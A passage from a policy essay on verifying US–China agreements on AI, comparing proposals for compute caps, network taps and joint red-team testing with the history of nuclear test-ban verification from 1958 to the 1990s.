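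Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent gave the clearest account of the agreement the next day, saying both presidents wanted humans to be involved in any military decision that used AI and believed AI should not be able to start major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent did not describe how either side could check the other's compliance, and an outside observer probably could not tell whether a human had approved an attack.

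Trust between the two countries did not noticeably increase. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held a separate session in November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

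#### Why notification is not verification

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental conflict. She notes that they are not arms control, because they have no means of verification or enforcement. They leave both countries free to develop AI as they like.

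A notification contains only what a government has chosen to report. If the two countries had agreed to limit training runs to 10²⁶ operations, a government that secretly exceeded the limit would not report it, and the other could not infer compliance from silence. Even an honest government can only report what it knows. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took days to realise that its own models were responsible, so the American government could not have warned anyone promptly by relying on OpenAI.

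Notifications could still become useful for verification later. If one government learned of a serious incident from its own sources, it could check whether the other had reported it, and over time it would get some idea of how far to trust the reports. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare a country's declarations with what they find. Exchanging test methods might also help, because an agreement that restricted dangerous capabilities would need tests that both countries accepted. But neither government has promised to take either step.

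The two governments could have taken the idea of sharing information about incidents from the 2020 report, which suggested it, or from the scientists in Venice, who included incident reporting among the measures they wanted governments to adopt. They could equally have taken it from the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, to which journalists compared it. Wherever the idea came from, the governments chose a measure that needs no new technology and reveals very little. Verification would have required them to agree on a limit first, which they have not done.

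When the Geneva experts met in 1958, both governments said they wanted a test ban, so the experts had a fairly clear question to answer. Researchers such as Shih and colleagues are now working out which claims about AI the two countries could check, but no government has yet asked for the answer. The Asia Society analysts expect the official process to take at least one to two years and to start with narrow topics such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They think it might extend to loss of control and self-improving AI in the most optimistic case.

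### The time available for AI

Commercial demand will produce some AI verification tools whatever scientists propose. Banks and stock exchanges already buy devices that copy network traffic, and Nvidia's customers want to monitor their chips. The second premise, that nobody would otherwise do the work in time, is more plausible for work that few companies would pay for, such as building a sealed monitoring box that two hostile governments both trust, or running a long series of test attacks by people trying to cheat a treaty. Amodo also thinks progress is too slow in these areas.

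The time limit is harder to meet for AI verification than it was for seismology. Monitoring met the American standard about ten years after the Geneva conference, and earthquakes and explosions did not change during that time. What AI verifiers need to detect keeps changing. Suppose that the computation needed for a dangerous capability starts at 10²⁶ operations and falls by two-thirds every year. The table uses the same assumptions about H100 chips as before.

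| Time until the tools are ready | Operations needed by then | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 3.5 years, as for VELA's first useful results | About 2 × 10²⁴ | 620 |
| 5 years, the estimate by Harack and colleagues | About 4 × 10²³ | 120 |
| 10 years, as for seismology | About 2 × 10²¹ | Fewer than 1 |

Efficiency is unlikely to improve so steadily, and small training runs have gained much less from new methods than large ones, so the last row is probably too pessimistic. Even so, a research programme that took as long as the one in seismology could deliver an excellent way of monitoring large data centres after the dangerous work had moved to small ones. This makes an early start more valuable, but it also means that even work begun early is more likely to finish too late.

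AI may shorten the research. Anthropic's models already write most of the company's code, and similar models could write much of the software for repeating computations and analysing power readings. They would help less with the slower steps. Manufacturers have to produce the sealed hardware, data-centre operators have to install it, and red teams from more than one country need time to attack it before either government will rely on it.

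## Naming a goal and testing methods without fixing a design

Verification tools take so long to build that work on them has to start early, but the more a proposal says about how they will work, the more of it later tests can contradict. One option is for governments or scientists to name the goal now, start jointly testing possible methods, and choose the instruments and numbers only when they have results.

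To be worth adopting, this approach has to meet three conditions. It has to attract money and official attention before anyone has said what to build. A test that goes badly has to lead to a better method rather than end the talks. And governments have to be able to change the design until they know enough to choose one. Three attempts at joint testing in the history of the test ban met different parts of this standard.

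### The Group of Scientific Experts

From 1958 to 1973, governments occasionally sent seismologists to meetings in Geneva. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded after the last of these that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a standing group with a political mandate. On 22 July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts.

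Its job was to specify an international system for detecting and identifying seismic events, made up of stations, communication links and data centres. The experts did not have to decide whether a test ban was a good idea or how much verification would be enough. Sixteen countries attended the first session that August, including the United States, Sweden, India and Egypt. The Soviet Union joined within about a year, and a Chinese expert was attending by 1986.

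The group divided seismic data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of each signal, including its arrival time and strength. Level II was the full recording, which a station would send only on request. In small trials in 1978, analysts measured the signals by eye and sent their readings by telex over the lines that weather services used. Three global trials followed.

| Trial | Dates | Data exchanged | Where scientists analysed them |
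|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1984 | Summaries, mostly over weather-service lines | Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| Second | 1991 | Summaries and full recordings, over high-speed links | The same four cities |
| Third | January 1995 to February 2000 | Data collected in real time, at first only seismic | One prototype centre in Arlington |

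The trials mostly used natural earthquakes, so nobody had to set off a bomb. According to the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament, the second trial mainly tested procedures for getting data out of the stations, processing them and sending back the results. More than 50 countries took part in the third trial, and its analysts listed 99,212 events, or more than 50 a day.

The design changed a great deal. Telex carried about 80 bits a second, so the 3.1 megabytes the network exchanged each day in 1991 would have taken three and a half days to send. If governments had written the 1978 system into a treaty, they would have been stuck with it. The experts also replaced the four data centres with one. In 1994 they planned for 58 primary stations and 93 auxiliary ones, but the 1996 treaty specified 50 and 120.

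Much of the experts' work became part of that treaty's monitoring system, including the two kinds of station and the single data centre. The prototype centre's software moved to Vienna in stages, ending in early 2002. Many members of the group later worked for the new organisation or represented their governments there. The treaty's three other networks, which detect sound waves in the air and the oceans and sample the air for radioactive material, are modelled on the seismic one.

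This is good evidence that a design can stay open for a long time and still be ready when governments want it. The experts worked on a specification from the start but put off committing to it, and each trial gave them a reason to revise it.

The group's record offers less evidence about the risk of discredit, because for most of those twenty years no treaty depended on its results and opponents of a ban had little reason to attack them. The work also did not produce a ban by itself. The test-ban treaty's preparatory commission has 187 member states but still runs the monitoring system provisionally, because the treaty has not entered into force (CTBTO, 2025).

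### The private stations of 1986

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the aim was to show that verification was not an obstacle to a halt in testing.

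The first station was running in Kazakhstan on 9 July, six weeks later. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes how researchers from three American universities began with portable instruments while Soviet workers prepared permanent sites with boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep. On 21 July the station recorded a magnitude 4.6 event 626 kilometres away. It had no Soviet nuclear tests to record, because the Soviet Union had suspended testing and did not resume until February 1987.

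The scientists mainly wanted to learn how well the rock in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves, the question behind the dispute over Soviet yields. According to a research grant listed by Grantome, the only regional data from outside the Soviet literature had until then come from stations in countries to the south, such as Iran and India.

The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites for the American half of the project, near the Nevada test site, only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the cable method that Reagan preferred. The seismologists did not accept these conditions, and NRDC went ahead and chose the sites without them.

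NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year, mostly funded by private foundations among its major funders. NRDC hoped to hand the project over to the American government. The White House rejected a plan for government stations in 1987, but in April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey started a joint programme with the Soviet Academy. Van der Vink and Paine say the consortium approached the academy after recognising that the Soviet Union would now allow such stations. By 1993 the programme had 11 stations operating and was installing seven more.

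This is the clearest case of a small test steering later work, but the project's political effects are harder to judge. NRDC, which had an obvious interest in claiming success, says the project helped persuade the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, though Congress later dropped the measure. In *Советско-американский проект* (*The Soviet–American Project*), a Russian history, Amramina and Pilipenko credit it with helping to restart the official talks. But the American government went on accusing the Soviet Union of likely violations until 1990.

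### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments ran their own test in 1988. In September 1987, their foreign ministers had agreed in principle on a joint experiment, but the Americans wanted to use CORRTEX and the Soviets wanted seismic measurements. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports that they agreed that December to let each side measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site, using either method. If a method proved accurate, the governments would include it in the verification rules for the threshold treaty of 1974 and a related treaty of 1976.

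Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories worked out the details in Geneva. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the idea was to let each side's experts check the accuracy of the other's measurements. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second in Kazakhstan on 14 September. On the day of the first test, the White House said the purpose was to make it easier to agree on effective verification for the threshold treaty (Reagan Library, 1988).

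The Nevada test might have discredited CORRTEX, which measured an American explosion as over the legal limit. But the chief American negotiator said the yield was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it. The margin of error the Americans had already stated for CORRTEX meant that even its higher reading, 163 kilotons, was compatible with a true yield as low as 125 kilotons.

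A surprising measurement did much less damage than the Hardtack II data had done in 1959, partly because the governments had a stated margin of error to compare it with, and partly because both wanted an agreement on the threshold treaty by then. We can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. The two sides finished the new rules in 1990 and allowed both methods, so in this case the governments chose the design after the test.

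Outside scientists learned less than they might have because the American government refused to release the data from the Soviet test. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Soviet Union had given permission to release it.

### The ozone model

Environmental diplomacy offers another way to put off the details. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to protecting the ozone layer, mainly through research, and left binding limits to later agreements. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Almost every country has joined both treaties, and none has withdrawn.

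Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adapts this model to an agreement between NATO countries and China that caps the computation used to train a model. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, so Finke would impose the cap at once and leave only the conditions for raising it until later. The plan works like this:

1. The cap applies from the first day, and the members set up a new organisation.
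2. Over five years, the organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap. They must deal with AI systems escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society.
3. If the members accept the conditions, they can raise the cap as each condition is met.
4. If they can't agree, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

A member could also leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

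The plan has the advantage that nobody has to say today what would make advanced AI safe. But it doesn't put off the question of verification. Countries could sign the Vienna Convention without knowing what they would have to limit or how anyone would check. Under Finke's plan, they would need a specific cap and a working way to verify it when they signed. A government that disliked the cap could also reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to end.

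Finke is right that delay has serious drawbacks. At the middle rate of efficiency gains used earlier, the computation needed for a given capability would fall to about a tenth over a gap as long as the one between Vienna and Montreal. A closer copy of the Vienna Convention would commit governments to joint research on verification now and to limits later. It would be easier to sign than Finke's agreement, but it would restrain nobody until the limits took effect.

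### Plans for joint testing of AI verification

Several recent proposals for AI verification try to start work without settling on one method. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Scher presents the 28 ways of checking on AI research as candidates and warns that some may prove undesirable. Three other proposals describe in more detail how the work might proceed.

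#### Turning goals into claims

In a paper published on 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues look at how to turn a broad goal into a claim that somebody can check. For example, "neither country will secretly train a dangerous model" is too vague to test, but evidence could support or contradict the claim that "no data centre in this country has carried out an undeclared training run of more than 10²⁶ operations".

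They discuss three approaches to checking such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the names, oversight could mean an inspector reading training code, proof a cryptographic attestation, and infrastructure a network tap. They describe the approaches as complementary, which is sensible because each would fail in a different way. An inspector can be misled, the secret key a chip uses for attestation can leak, and a tap covers only the sites where it is installed.

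The paper also considers how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. The scholars' own collaboration is a small example, but they do not speak for any government, and they say officials and companies will need to be involved in practical arrangements.

#### A staged agreement

By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) commits to a very strict design from the start, with the full text of a treaty. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility.

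An appendix describes how governments might get there in stages, although the writers call this a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

| Stage | What the United States and China would do | Work on verification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue a joint declaration on responsible AI | Begin research and start tracking chips |
| 2 | Set up secure channels, and tell each other about data centres and large training runs | Build working prototypes |
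| 3 | Negotiate limits | Test ways of checking how chips are used |
| 4 | Bring the full agreement into force | Put the system into operation |

Two later stages cover solving the safety problems and then developing superintelligence. The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved in September 2026 would fit the second stage, but neither government has promised the disclosures that go with it.

The treaty text also includes ways to change its own numbers. A technical body would test legally trained models to see whether the thresholds were still low enough. It could then change definitions and methods unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, vetoed the change. Larger amendments would need the council's consensus, and a conference would review the whole agreement every three years.

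This would make the treaty easier to update than a threshold that a legislature has to change, but some numbers could still be hard to change. For instance, a country would have to accept at most 20 challenge inspections a year, and the council could change that number only by consensus. The test-ban negotiators never agreed on a similar quota.

#### Daley's test cycles

Daley would have scientists agree on the rules of a test before they know the results. The most important rule is a shared threat model, which describes what they assume the cheating side can do. For example, they might assume that the cheater can hide 20,000 chips and tamper with any equipment on its own territory, but cannot bribe the other side's inspectors. Testers would also disclose who paid them, let others repeat their work and publish margins of error.

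Daley hopes this will make it harder for opponents to stop an agreement by inventing a new way to cheat. They could still propose one, but testers would try it out under the same rules as the others. The test-ban negotiators had no such procedure for settling the dispute over decoupling.

The tests would measure what a system detects, how quickly it gives a warning and what it reveals by accident. For the last measure, an unusual one, testers would question the system repeatedly and combine the answers with other data, as a spy would, to see what secrets they could work out. Daley wants short cycles of testing and revision, which laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists could begin unofficially or in separate national exercises.

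Governments might also need institutions before the tests are finished. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends setting up an incomplete verification system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly once leaders want to. This is riskier than testing alone because an incomplete system can fail in public, but governments would not have to create an inspectorate during a crisis.

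### One proposal in three wordings

The difference between a goal, a performance requirement and a design is easiest to see when something goes wrong. Take the earlier example of a country with a million H100s, where a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations would use 0.8 percent of a year's computing. A scientist who wanted to verify that no such run had taken place could propose any of these:

- **Goal:** Each government must be able to gain confidence that the other has carried out no undeclared training run above the agreed limit.
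- **Performance requirement:** Verifiers must have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations within a year.
- **Design:** Every data centre with more than 5,000 chips must have network taps, and verifiers must repeat 300 randomly chosen pieces of work a year.

If the run takes place on chips with taps and every check of falsely described work exposes it, 300 checks have about a 91 percent chance of catching the run.

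Now suppose that a red team finds a way to disguise false descriptions, so that a check exposes only one in three. The earlier formula, for a share p of falsely described work and n checks, then needs one more term, d, for the chance that a check exposes a false description:

P = 1 − (1 − d × p)ⁿ

With d at one-third, the chance falls from 91 percent to 55 percent. As with Hardtack II, the method still works, but much less well than its designers thought.

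Governments that had signed the design would have to renegotiate. Tripling the number of checks to 900 would bring the chance back to 91 percent, a fix similar to the extra seismographs that the American science advisers wanted for the Geneva system. But more checks mean more disruption and more opportunities to spy, so the other side could ask for something in return or refuse.

The performance requirement would not change. Engineers could compare the 55 percent detection rate with the required 90 percent and work out how many more checks they needed, or switch to another method. But opponents could quote the 55 percent, and a system that misses almost half of violations would sound like a failure to the public.

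The goal would remain unchanged, but it would be little help because it does not specify whether 55 percent is enough. One government could therefore carry on as before while the other lost confidence.

A second kind of surprise would be worse because it would make the design useless. Suppose developers learn to split the run among sites with fewer than 5,000 chips each, none of which needs a tap. The chance of detection would drop to zero, however many checks the verifiers carried out elsewhere. It would also be zero if the red team's disguise worked every time, since repeating a check that always fails would not help. In either case, a government that had signed only the goal or the requirement could move to a different method without reopening the treaty.

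The goal fits best in a public statement or a framework agreement. Testers need a performance requirement from the start to tell whether a method has passed, but they can label it provisional and publish it with a margin of error. The number of checks and how large a site must be to need a tap belong in technical rules that specialists can revise, as Scher and colleagues suggest. This arrangement would not have stopped Teller from attacking the Geneva system, but it would have let the science advisers add seismographs without contradicting an agreed text.

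### Whether joint testing is too slow

The Group of Scientific Experts took eight years to reach its first global trial and twenty to get its work into a treaty. Daley calls it an imperfect model for this reason, and adds that it worked within existing arms-control institutions, which have no equivalent for AI yet.

The other precedents were much faster. The first private station was running six weeks after the agreement, and the Joint Verification Experiment took eight months from the December statement to the first explosion. Both were designed to answer narrow questions with instruments that scientists already had. The experts' group was building a worldwide system, and it took longer partly because it was waiting for communications to improve and for governments to want a ban.

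AI researchers could run narrow tests just as quickly. Lucid Computing's pilot on two servers, for example, is scheduled to take 18 months. But at the same middle rate, the number of chips needed for a dangerous run falls by a factor of about five every 18 months, so each test should be designed for the size of run that will be dangerous when the test ends.

### Testing as a way to avoid an agreement

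Officials who oppose an agreement may support tests of verification methods because testing takes time. Van der Vink and Paine quote a 1988 report in *Scientific American* that White House officials had privately admitted wanting to appear to be making progress towards a test ban, to draw attention away from its real supporters. CORRTEX, which was no use for monitoring a complete ban, suited this purpose well.

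Governments can also agree to a test and then not carry it out. In 1979, during talks on a complete ban, the United States proposed an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later, but by then it had intervened in Afghanistan, and the United States decided that its new technology export controls prevented it from supplying the equipment.

The best protection is to decide in advance what will happen if the tests succeed. In the December 1987 statement, the two governments promised that accurate methods would become part of the treaties' verification rules, and they did. This worked because both governments wanted to finish those treaties. Such a promise would not have committed the Reagan administration to a complete ban, which it opposed.

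It also matters which method the scientists test. Network taps on declared data centres are a natural place to start, because engineers can build them and companies can host them. But two governments could spend years improving them without getting closer to finding a secret data centre. A joint programme would be harder to use as a delaying tactic if it also included, for instance, an exercise in which one team hid some chips and another searched for them.

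### Secrets that tests could reveal

Secrecy caused the experts' group little difficulty because it mostly exchanged earthquake records. A test on a working AI data centre could reveal a company's training methods or a government's military projects. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their proposed treaty.

Their text deals with this only in part. Inspectors would have to protect sensitive information and pass on only what was relevant, but the technical body would then give everything it had to the American and Chinese governments unfiltered. Daley instead wants equipment that collects as little as possible and lets the inspected side see what it has collected. If the two governments insist on judging the evidence for themselves, as Scher and colleagues expect, the data must be filtered before they leave the site.

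Early tests can avoid most of the danger by using published models, invented workloads and rented chips, which leave nothing valuable to steal. Harack and colleagues argue that near-term research can reduce the security concerns that would otherwise block a later agreement. Such tests would not prove that a system could protect real secrets, but they could reveal security flaws that engineers could fix before a government had anything at risk.

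The results can be dangerous too, because people can learn how to cheat from a full report of how a red team defeated a monitor. Daley suggests giving sensitive tests to a panel that both sides trust, which would publish its conclusions and margins of error but keep the methods secret. However, secrecy can prevent independent checks, as it did when the American government withheld the data from 1988 and independent seismologists could not use them to check its claims about Soviet tests.

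### Finding money for an open-ended goal

A funder may not know how to act on a goal alone. The Berkner panel's costed list of projects was funded, but no funding can be clearly traced to the broader call from Venice. If only detailed proposals attract funding, putting off the choice of a design also delays the research.

The NRDC project suggests that a proposal can be exact about the next experiment without fixing the design of a treaty. It named three sites in Kazakhstan, listed the instruments and gave a cost for the first year, but it did not specify how many stations a test-ban treaty should require or where they should go. The foundations were paying for the experiment, not for the design of a treaty.

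Scientists who want money for AI verification could likewise leave the treaty's methods open while asking for two racks of chips, 18 months and a red team from each country.
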